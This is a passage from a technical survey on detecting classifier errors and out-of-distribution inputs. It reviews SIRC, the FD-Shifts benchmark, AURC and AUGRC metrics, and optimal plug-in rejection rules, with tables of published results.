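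S₂ can be useless for finding misclassified inputs, as long as it provides information about OOD inputs that S₁ lacks. The combined score is

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for MSP. The first factor is how far the input's S₁ falls below that maximum, and the second factor enlarges this gap when S₂ is low.

Xia and Bouganis set the constants a and b without OOD examples. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S₂ on ID data, then set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ. The table shows the effect of these settings on an input with an MSP of 0.95. The last column gives the MSP at which an input with an average S₂ would have the same combined score.

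| Second score S₂ | Multiplier | Combined score C | Equivalent MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ (average for ID data) | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| μ − 3σ | 2 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| μ − 5σ | 8.39 | −0.42 | 0.60 |

The multiplier is close to 1 for most ID inputs, so SIRC ranks them almost as MSP does. The multiplier has a large effect only on inputs whose features are very unusual.

A weighted sum, S₁ + cS₂, cannot do this. If c is large enough to lower the last input's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, each standard deviation of S₂ changes the score by 0.07. Two ordinary ID images with the same MSP would then score 0.14 apart if one were a standard deviation above the average S₂ and the other a standard deviation below. S₂ contains little information about which is correctly classified, so this difference mostly adds noise to the ranking. With SIRC, two such images with an MSP of 0.95 differ by the equivalent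 of less than 0.01.

In a plot with S₁ on the horizontal axis and S₂ on the vertical axis, a threshold on a weighted sum is a sloping straight line. SIRC's boundary, by contrast, is almost vertical where S₂ is normal or high, so S₂ has little effect there, and it bends toward the maximum S₁ as S₂ falls. At a threshold of C = −0.2, an input with an average S₂ needs an MSP of at least 0.81 to be accepted. The required MSP rises to 0.90 when S₂ is at μ − 3σ and 0.98 at μ − 5σ.

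### How the results depend on the inputs

These are the AUROCs for separating correct ID images from each group of inputs to reject, using the same ResNet-50 networks:

| Score | Misclassified ID | OOD, average of nine datasets | Near-OOD ImageNet classes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 92.9% |
| Negative entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 90.1% | 93.4% | 85.9% | 96.7% |
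| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 95.4% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 98.5% |

SIRC detected more OOD inputs than entropy alone and was just as good at finding errors. It did not help with near-OOD images, and ViM was better on textures. SIRC's advantage over ViM is that a poor second score does little harm. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than chance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified ID images, energy alone accepted 14% of these frames, while ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 45%. Adding the residual through SIRC raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

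The best score for joint rejection depends on what share of inputs are OOD. Joint AUROC is a weighted average of the first two columns, so one can calculate the share at which one score overtakes another. With a 19% error rate and the average OOD results, energy overtakes MSP only when about 60% of all inputs are OOD, while SIRC overtakes MSP at about 2%. An operator who expects few OOD inputs therefore has a reason to use SIRC but not energy.

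Xia and Bouganis found a similar pattern when they varied the share of OOD inputs and the relative penalty for accepting them. MSP was best when misclassified inputs accounted for most of the risk. More OOD inputs, or a higher penalty for accepting them, favored the other scores. Energy and ViM could then do much better than MSP on far-OOD data such as textures and noise, but they were always worse on OOD photographs that resembled ImageNet. SIRC improved on MSP in most conditions.

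Xia and Bouganis (2024) extended this work in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, adding nearest-neighbor distance as a possible second score. They found that different second scores helped with different OOD datasets, so they developed SIRC+, which combines several. SIRC's formula is reasonable, but it was not derived as the optimal way to combine scores.

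### Methods that make errors harder to find

The same conflict appears without any OOD inputs in the test. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, examined training methods that improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, MixUp reduced a 110-layer ResNet's expected calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0%, but its AUROC for failure prediction also fell, from 90.8% to 86.9%. Zhu and colleagues then added OOD methods in their 2024 paper. The table gives the AUROC for failure prediction with the same architecture:

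| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| MixUp | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Label smoothing | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Maximum logit | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 69.0% |

The maximum logit, energy and ODIN use the same trained network as MSP, so their lower results come from the score alone. The other methods change the network.

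Label smoothing trains the network toward a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class. This reduces overconfidence, but Zhu and colleagues found that it also lowered the confidence of correctly classified images, so their scores overlapped more with those of misclassified images. Confidence became less reliable for ranking correct predictions above errors, even though calibration improved.

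For the OOD methods, Zhu and colleagues compare the optimal rules for the two tasks. Chow's rule, which is optimal for rejecting errors, rejects an input when no class is probable enough. The optimal OOD detector rejects inputs that are too rare in the ID distribution compared with the OOD distribution. In the earlier example with two classes centered at 0 and 4, Chow's rule rejects x = 2, and a density rule rejects x = 12. Zhu and colleagues argue that OOD inputs can also fall between the known classes, where both rules reject them. This would explain why MSP is a fairly good baseline for both tasks even though it misses inputs like x = 12.

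Outlier Exposure has a related problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that training a network to separate ID images from outliers pushes the confidence scores of ID images closer together. *OpenMix* (2023) also reports that Outlier Exposure does not help identify misclassified inputs, and proposes training on transformed outliers that the network learns to reject as uncertain.

Changing the network can avoid this conflict. Zhu and colleagues looked for flat minima, weight settings where small changes hardly affect the training loss. They reasoned that if small changes to the weights rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, right answers must have a comfortable margin of confidence. Their method computes the gradient for each training step at a nearby point where the loss is higher, and averages the weights from late in training. With MSP as the score, this raised the AUROC to 94.1% on CIFAR-10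 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. It also reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy hardly changed. They also report good OOD detection.

### Detectors that reject misclassified inputs

Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what OOD detectors actually reject. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data:

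| Comparison (AUROC) | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against OOD | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| Correct against misclassified | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| Misclassified against OOD | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| OOD detection | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Joint rejection | 84.9% | 86.7% |

MSP could not separate misclassified inputs from OOD ones at all, so many of its false alarms in OOD detection were inputs that the classifier got wrong. Both scores were better at joint rejection than at OOD detection, as were nearly all the methods Cen and colleagues tested, on both images and video.

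ODIN was also better than MSP at joint rejection here, unlike in Kim and colleagues' benchmark. It was worse at separating misclassified inputs but better at separating OOD inputs, and this test had almost four times as many OOD inputs as misclassified ones. Based on the figures in the table, ODIN has the higher joint AUROC whenever there are more than about 1.3 OOD inputs for each misclassified one.

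Changing the softmax temperature shows the trade-off within a single score. Cen and colleagues used a network with pre-training, which means that it had first learned from a larger dataset:

| Temperature | Correct against misclassified | Correct against OOD | OOD detection | Joint rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 85.9% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 92.9% | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 93.9% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
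| 20 | 85.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 92.9% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 improves OOD detection much more than it worsens error detection. Above 5, OOD detection still improves slightly, but joint rejection does not. Tuning the temperature for OOD detection alone would therefore lead to the highest value in the table and lower the AUROC for error detection by almost five percentage points.

Pre-training itself did not have this drawback. It raised MSP's AUROC from 75.6% to 85.9% for OOD detection and from 84.9% to 90.5% for joint rejection, and it raised classification accuracy from 73% to 86%. Outlier exposure methods also separated correctly classified inputs from OOD ones better, but most of them made misclassified inputs harder to detect. Cen and colleagues suggest that pre-training may give the network more images like the ID ones, while outlier exposure adds only OOD data.

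They also found that the features of misclassified inputs were more similar to those of correctly classified inputs than to those of OOD inputs. The features therefore contain information that distinguishes errors from OOD inputs, but the softmax-based scores discard it.

### When novelty is what matters

One could reply that these papers evaluate OOD detectors on a task they weren't designed for. Suppose a biologist uses a classifier to look for unknown species in camera-trap photographs. Flagging a misidentified fox would be a false alarm and waste the biologist's time. MSP would be a poor choice here because it doesn't separate errors from unfamiliar inputs well. Energy's higher scores for misclassified images would be an improvement.

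The best method can change with the goal even when a few OOD examples are available. Cen and colleagues gave several detectors five examples of each OOD class. SSD, which uses Mahalanobis distances to the training data and to these examples, was best at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 97.9%, but its AUROC for separating correct from misclassified inputs was only 70.1%. Their own method, which combines MSP with nearest-neighbor distances, had AUROCs of 94.2% for OOD detection and 88.0% for separating correct from misclassified inputs, and was the best at joint rejection.

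The reply is right about users like the biologist, but papers on OOD detection often justify it by the danger of acting on a wrong prediction in medicine or driving, as Xia and Bouganis point out. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* argues that if the goal is reliable classification of the accepted inputs, OOD detection and selective classification become parts of one problem. For that goal, a higher AUROC on an OOD benchmark does not by itself show that a system will make fewer harmful mistakes.

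Novelty alone may not be a reason to reject an input. Kim and colleagues note that a classifier that only distinguishes dogs from cats doesn't need to flag a new breed of dog, but a breed classifier does. They also argue that a self-driving car should recognize when a traffic sign is new to it.

Some systems need to reject both likely errors and OOD inputs, and also tell them apart. A hospital might send an ambiguous scan to a second doctor, but return a scan of the wrong body part to the technician. Xia and Bouganis argue that confusing errors with OOD inputs does no harm in joint rejection, but this assumes every rejected input is handled the same way. The hospital could use a joint score to decide which scans to withhold and a separate novelty score to decide where to send them.

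## Testing every score against the classifier's actual errors, 2022 to 2024

A confidence score meant to prevent wrong answers should be tested on whether it separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever kind of input caused the errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of this kind in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and found that no published method beat simple softmax scores across a realistic range of inputs. Studies of medical images, runtime monitors and ImageNet classifiers gave similar results, although researchers disagreed about how to measure success.

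### Four fields with four tests

Jaeger and colleagues noticed that papers in four fields gave almost the same reason for their work: classifiers can fail silently on live data, so users need a score that reveals the failures. The fields were misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification, which estimates how unsure a model is. Each field used its own tests, so researchers rarely compared methods from different fields, even when the methods had the same purpose. For example, nobody had compared ConfidNet with Deep Gamblers, although the two are technically similar.

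Like Xia and Bouganis, they mainly object that papers on OOD detection present their methods as a way to catch a classifier's failures but score them against an outlier label. This label records whether an image came from outside the training distribution, not whether the classifier got it wrong.

Covariate shift also makes the outlier label ambiguous. A classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly classify a photograph of an ape species that was missing from its training data, and it is unclear whether that photograph should count as an outlier. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels for problems that involve no classifier, such as finding anomalies in unlabeled data.

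Misclassification detection rightly tests scores against the classifier's actual errors, but some methods change the classifier, so different methods are tested on different sets of errors. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 answers, and its score separates them from the correct answers with an AUROC of 80%. A new training method causes 10 more errors among the same 100 answers, all with scores below those of every correct answer. The AUROC rises to about 90%, even though the classifier now makes twice as many errors.

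Uncertainty researchers often use measures such as cross-entropy, which mix ranking with calibration and apply only to class probabilities. Researchers in selective classification already had a suitable goal but mostly tested on data that resembled the training set.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

To compare methods from all four fields, Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts. It uses six datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the animal photographs of iWildCam, the tissue images of CAMELYON-17, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader categories. The tests cover five situations:

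| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Same distribution | Ordinary test images |
| Corruption | CIFAR images with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths |
| Sub-class shift | Tissue from another hospital, or an unseen breed of a known animal |
| New classes, near-OOD | CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier |
| New classes, far-OOD | House numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier |

For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The scores included MSP, the entropy of the softmax outputs, the maximum logit, ConfidNet and the Deep Gamblers reserve. They also tested versions of the softmax scores with Monte Carlo dropout, and a 2018 method by Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor in which the network learns to output its own confidence. They tested the Mahalanobis score only on the transformer.

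They compared methods by AURC because it reflects both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the score ranks them. In the new-class tests, they left out misclassified ID images to keep the focus on new classes. Those tests therefore measure how well a score separates correctly classified ID images from OOD inputs, not how well it rejects misclassified ID images and OOD inputs together.

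The table gives some of the results for the transformer, with AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, same distribution | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100, same distribution | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (near-OOD) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
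| SVHN against held-out digits (near-OOD) | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| SVHN against Tiny ImageNet (far-OOD) | 52.0 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

The scores designed for OOD detection did better on new classes and worse everywhere else. The differences in the last row are larger than they look, because 29% of the images in that test are OOD and even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 47. MSP was 5 points above that minimum, and Mahalanobis was 3 points above it.

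Jaeger and colleagues write that OOD scores had already lost their advantage on near-OOD classes, except on SVHN. Their own results are more mixed, since Mahalanobis also came first on the near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but was the worst of the transformer's scores on unseen iWildCam animals.

With the convolutional networks, learned confidence scores did badly on some datasets that their original papers had not used. On ordinary iWildCam test images, AURC was 143 for ConfidNet, 101 for the Deep Gamblers reserve and 96 for DeVries and Taylor's method, compared with 62 for MSP and 53 for MSP with Monte Carlo dropout. On CAMELYON-17, however, ConfidNet (5.0) and the reserve (4.1) both beat MSP with dropout (6.9). On tissue from another hospital, ConfidNet was still the best, but the reserve fell well behind MSP.

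Training with the Deep Gamblers loss sometimes helped. When Jaeger and colleagues ignored the reserve and scored the same networks by their MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, this combination was the best convolutional method on three of the six ordinary test sets. This supports the suspicion that Deep Gamblers is partly a way to train a better classifier.

The benchmark also tested the common distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Researchers associate each with a different measure of how a network's outputs vary under dropout. The aleatoric measure was generally better on ordinary test images, as expected, but it kept that advantage under distribution shift, where the epistemic measure should have done better because the inputs are unfamiliar.

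### How ConfidNet lost its advantage

In their original paper, Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet predicted errors slightly better than Monte Carlo dropout. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this on CIFAR-100 but also compared the accuracy of the classifiers:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for failure prediction | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| MSP with Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |

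Averaging over dropout runs changes some of the classifier's answers, which ConfidNet does not do, and results in about 22 fewer errors per 1,000 images. ConfidNet ranks its errors better, but not by enough to make up for having more of them. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10, by a much smaller margin.

### Confidence scores that round to one

Jaeger and colleagues also found that MSP often did worse than it should because of rounding. When the top logit exceeds the others by about 17 or more, softmax in standard 32-bit precision rounds to exactly 1, so all such inputs get the same score and can't be ranked. In 64-bit precision, this happens only when the gap reaches about 37.

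Vision transformers often produce leads this large. On CIFAR-10, 82% of the transformer's scores rounded to 1 in 32-bit precision, compared with 2% in 64-bit. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 94.9% in 64-bit precision, 85.9% in 32-bit and 69.3% in 16-bit, which saves disk space. The convolutional network's AUROC was 93.7% in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision.

Studies that compare a new score with a 32-bit MSP on a transformer may therefore overstate the improvement. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit precision or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Converting the softmax outputs afterwards would not help, because the differences between them are already lost.

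### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six datasets, with no deliberate shift in the data. The images included chest X-rays, retina photographs, breast ultrasounds and microscope images of kidney cells. The scores included ConfidNet, Trust Score, Monte Carlo dropout and averages over several networks.

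No method consistently beat the softmax score. The researchers repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs and got the same result. They trained every network with dropout, even when a method did not need it, so that differences in training would not affect the comparison.

Trust Score was unusually inconsistent. It did well on several datasets but poorly on the kidney cells and on pneumonia X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the features and found that the classes were less clearly separated on these two datasets. This may explain the poor results, since Trust Score compares distances to different classes.

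Softmax was a strong baseline only relative to the other scores. Its AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but at thresholds that sent 20% of correct predictions to a doctor unnecessarily, it still missed a large share of errors on most datasets.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every ID one. They could simulate this detector because a benchmark's labels identify which images are OOD. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of OOD images, which contained new classes, covariate shifts or adversarial attacks (changes designed to fool the network).

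Such a detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the tests with new classes, because it accepted every misclassified ID image. New classes should be its best case, since the network is always wrong about them. The detector missed a larger share of errors under covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of ID images, and a test contains 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. The detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. In live use, perhaps only 10 of 1,000 inputs belong to new classes. The network then makes about 60 errors, and the detector catches 10 of them, or about 17%.

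Guérin and colleagues prefer to define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and to judge a monitor by whether it rejects everything outside that scope. When they compared six monitors this way, Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors. It did not stand out when they scored the same monitors on OOD detection. They chose most of the thresholds using the test labels, so an operator could not expect to match these results.

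Their definition also suggests fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network classifies correctly. Engineers usually fit it to all the training data, including any images the network misclassifies. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the features of those 127 tended to lie far from those of the other images. With misclassified training images left out, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

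Dario and colleagues later adopted the idea but describe a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This looser wording suits tasks such as locating a runway, where few predictions are exactly right.

### The same shift with different classifiers

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao examine inputs with covariate shift, which are the hardest to label as outliers or not. Some earlier researchers wanted detectors to reject all such inputs, and others wanted classifiers to handle them all. Averly and Chao argue that the right choice depends on the classifier, so a detector should accept the images its classifier gets right and reject the rest.

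They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on altered or unusual ImageNet classes, and the share of images that MSP accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images:

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Accepted | CLIP accuracy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (other artistic styles) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
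| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to cause errors) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

CLIP classifies more shifted images correctly than ResNet-50 does. MSP also accepts more of them with CLIP, which would make it seem to work worse if the goal were to reject every shifted image. On ImageNet-R, at least 49% of the answers MSP accepts from ResNet-50 are wrong, even if it accepts every correct one. The minimum for CLIP is 34%.

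Averly and Chao then tested MSP, maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm, a score based on gradients, with several ImageNet classifiers. MSP was the best at rejecting misclassified ID images with every classifier, and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on shifted images. No score was clearly best at detecting new classes, where MSP did worse than other scores with the most accurate classifiers but did best with CLIP.

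More accurate classifiers usually made all three kinds of failure easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate but made misclassified in-distribution images and new classes harder to detect.

MSP was the best available score, but it was still unreliable. ImageNet-A consists of images that classifiers got wrong with high confidence. ResNet-50 classified none of them correctly, yet MSP accepted more than four in five.

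### Does softmax depend too much on scale?

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) likewise combines ordinary, covariate-shifted and new-class inputs in one task, but it argues against softmax scores on the grounds that rescaling all the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change how MSP ranks the answers without changing the answers.

The paper instead proposes scores based on margins, the simplest of which is the largest logit minus the second largest. In the earlier temperature example, halving the logits of two images, (5, 4, −5) and (2, 0, 0), reversed the order of their MSPs. It only reduces their margins from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1, so the second image still has the higher score. The paper reports that its margin scores were more effective and reliable than existing ones on a variety of tasks and classifiers.

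When one class is the only serious alternative, 1 − MSP is close to exp(−margin) for large margins, so MSP and the margin give nearly the same ranking. Using the margin is like choosing a very low softmax temperature, whereas ODIN uses a very high one. Margins also avoid the rounding problem, because subtraction does not push large values toward 1.

Sensitivity to scale is not necessarily a fault, though. An image with logits of 5, 4 and −5 and an image with logits of 5, 4 and 4 both have a margin of 1, but their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.58. The second MSP is lower because that image has two strong alternatives, and the margin ignores one of them. Whether it helps to include the other alternative depends on the classifier, so the scale argument alone is not enough to show which score is better.

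### AUROC, AURC and excess AURC

Bernhardt and colleagues agreed with Jaeger and colleagues about softmax, but the two groups disagreed about whether the evaluation should count the classifier's accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues rejected risk-coverage curves because an average of several networks can have a better curve just by making fewer errors. They used AUROC instead, to measure only how well the scores rank correct predictions above errors. Jaeger and colleagues wanted accuracy to count, because a method that causes extra errors should not benefit from detecting them.

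The disagreement matters only when methods change the classifier's answers. An engineer choosing a score for a finished classifier can use AUROC, because the classifier makes the same errors whichever score is used. Comparing whole systems also requires counting each system's errors.

Excess AURC, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018, is an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which for a classifier with accuracy a is about

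(1 − a) + a · ln a

Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, a. A random score has an AURC equal to the error rate, 1 − a, so its excess AURC is −a · ln a. That is 0.095 for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.307 for one with 60%, although both rankings are equally useless. Traub and colleagues conclude that excess AURC measures neither the ranking alone nor the performance of the whole system.

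### Counting errors among all inputs

Traub and colleagues also criticize AURC for giving too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted answers. If the highest-ranked answer is wrong, the risk starts at 100% and falls slowly as the system accepts more answers. They propose dividing by the total number of inputs instead, and call the result the generalized risk. AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk coverage curve.

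One score might rank five answers from most to least confident, with the wrong ones first and last. A second score might rank five answers with the wrong ones second and fourth.

| Answers accepted | Errors at 1 and 5: selective risk | Generalized risk | Errors at 2 and 4: selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% | 33% | 20% |
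| 4 | 25% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Averaging the selective risks gives an AURC of 0.497 for the first list and 0.347 for the second. AUGRC is the area under the generalized risks when they are joined by straight lines, starting from zero when the system accepts nothing. For the first list this is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.20, and the second list also gives 0.20. Both lists have 60% accuracy and 50% AUROC, but AURC makes the first look much worse.

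The imbalance grows with the length of the list. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds almost eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place, but only about twice as much to AUGRC.

AUGRC has a simple relation to accuracy a and to the AUROC for failure prediction:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

The first term is the penalty for ranking errors above correct answers, and the second would remain even with a perfect ranking. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always lowers AUGRC, which is not true of AURC. AUGRC puts scores on the same classifier in the same order as AUROC does.

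The formula also explains ConfidNet's result on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet's ranking term is 0.0217, slightly better than the 0.0231 for MSP with dropout. But its accuracy term is worse, at 0.0356 against 0.0300, so its AUGRC is worse too, at 0.057 against 0.053. MSP with dropout also has the better AURC.

The two measures often rank methods differently. Traub and colleagues used both to rank 13 methods on the ordinary test images of FD-Shifts, and the top three changed on five of the six datasets. They repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set to check that chance did not explain the changes. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the Deep Gamblers reserve score had higher accuracy than entropy with Monte Carlo dropout and was better at ranking correct predictions above errors, yet its AURC was worse because a handful of its 446 errors had very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous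 or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset.

The benchmark's main result also held with AUGRC as the measure. No method consistently beat MSP across all the tests, although adding Monte Carlo dropout to MSP helped in most of them.

AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC all assume that the system uses a single score (measures for two scores appeared in 2025 and 2026). They also average over thresholds that an operator may never use. Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, because a patient whose scan the system has accepted needs to know the error rate among accepted scans. In the five-answer example, an operator who accepts only the top answer should choose the second score, even though both scores have the same AUGRC.

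## The optimal rule for rejecting both kinds of input, 2023 to 2024

Chow's rule is the best way to reject ambiguous inputs, but it assumes every input belongs to a known class. SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's combination of two scores, also rejects unfamiliar inputs, but they chose its formula for its shape rather than deriving it. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derived the best rule for rejecting both kinds of input by extending Chow's comparison of expected losses to include OOD inputs. This rule depends on how common each input is among OOD data, which generally can't be estimated from ID training data.

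### Comparing the cost of accepting with the cost of rejecting

A system that can abstain can make three kinds of error. Narasimhan and colleagues assign a penalty of c_in to rejecting an ID input, c_out to accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out to accepting an ID input that the system misclassifies. The penalties sum to one, which only sets their scale.

Now take a single input x. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be its densities under the ID and OOD distributions, and let P be the probability of its most likely class if it is ID. Accepting x has an expected cost of

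(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − P) + c_out · p_out(x)

and rejecting it has an expected cost of c_in · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule. The system should reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − P) + c_out · g(x) > c_in

Here g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common x is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. If x never occurs in ID data, the system should always reject it. If the system accepts x, it should predict the most probable class, as in Chow's rule.

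The costs must also reflect how often OOD inputs arrive. If the number of OOD inputs per ID input doubles, the operator should double c_out relative to the other two costs, just as if each accepted OOD input had become twice as harmful.

Setting c_out to zero removes the likelihood ratio and leaves Chow's rule, which rejects an input when 1 − P exceeds c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to one, accepting a misclassified input carries no penalty. The rule then no longer depends on the class probability and becomes pure OOD detection, rejecting an input when g exceeds c_in / (1 − c_in).

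Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.2, so accepting a misclassified input costs 0.6. The rule then treats three inputs as follows:

| P | g | 0.6 × (1 − P) | 0.2 × g | Sum | Decision (reject above 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.026 | accept |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 | reject as ambiguous |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.406 | reject as unfamiliar |

No threshold on MSP can reproduce these decisions, because the accepted input and the unfamiliar one have the same class probability. The optimal rule in effect uses a different threshold for each input. With these costs, it accepts x only if P is at least (2 + g)/3. The required probability is 0.70 when g is 0.1 and 0.83 when g is 0.5, and no probability is high enough when g exceeds 1.

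With the same costs, the joint rule correctly handles the earlier example of two classes centered at 0 and 4. If OOD inputs are spread evenly from −8 to 12, the sum is 0.49 for the ambiguous measurement x = 2, 0.05 for the typical x = 4, and in the trillions for x = 12. Of these three measurements, the joint rule therefore accepts only x = 4, while Chow's rule also accepted x = 12 and the density rule also accepted x = 2.

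### Why MSP can miss an unseen class

Narasimhan and colleagues show that MSP can fail completely even when the OOD inputs come from a class that resembles the known ones. Suppose a classifier has learned only cats and dogs, and the system also receives foxes. One image has true probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.50 for fox. Another has 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. An ideal cat-and-dog classifier divides all the probability between the two classes it knows, so it gives both images 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Its MSP is 0.9 for both, although the second image is far more likely to show a fox.

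The ranking can even reverse. In a simulation with three known classes and one unseen class, each a round Gaussian cloud, the unseen class received clearly higher MSPs than the known ones. The maximum logit failed in the same way, and neither score contains any information about p_out.

### Putting existing scores into the rule

The simplest way to apply the rule is to replace P and g with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues' black-box plug-in rule uses MSP for P and the reciprocal of an existing OOD score for g, so the classifier needs no retraining. The user sets a relative penalty for accepting OOD inputs and the share of inputs the system may reject. A search over the one remaining parameter finds penalties that meet this limit. The method also needs the share of live inputs that are ID, which Narasimhan and colleagues treated as known in their experiments, although the results were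 not very sensitive to it.

The paper proves that poor estimates raise the loss above that of the optimal rule by at most four times the sum of two average errors. These are the error in the class probabilities and the error in p_in / (p_in + p_out), the chance that an input is ID if both kinds are equally common.

A score only needs to rank inputs correctly to separate ID from OOD inputs, but the sum also depends on the score's scale, and most OOD scores were not designed to have an accurate scale. If the estimate of g is ten times too high, the first input in the table gets a sum of 0.206, and the system rejects an ordinary input. If the estimate is ten times too low, the third input gets a sum of 0.046, and the system accepts an unfamiliar one.

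The experiments show how much this matters. Using an ImageNet classifier and eight OOD datasets, Narasimhan and colleagues compared their rule with SIRC, giving both the same OOD scores. With ViM's residual, the plug-in rule did better than SIRC on five of the eight datasets. With the sum of the features' absolute values, it did worse on all eight. They acknowledge that the rule often loses to SIRC when the estimated ratio is inaccurate. (It also did poorly in a later benchmark.)

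### Limiting rejections of ID inputs instead

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs that the system rejects, which suits an operator with only a few people to handle rejections. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, instead require the system to accept at least a share t of the ID inputs. Subject to that, they minimize

(1 − α) · selective risk on ID inputs + α · share of OOD inputs accepted

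where α sets how much OOD inputs matter. They prove that the best system ranks inputs by

s(x) = (1 − P) + (α · t / (1 − α)) · g(x)

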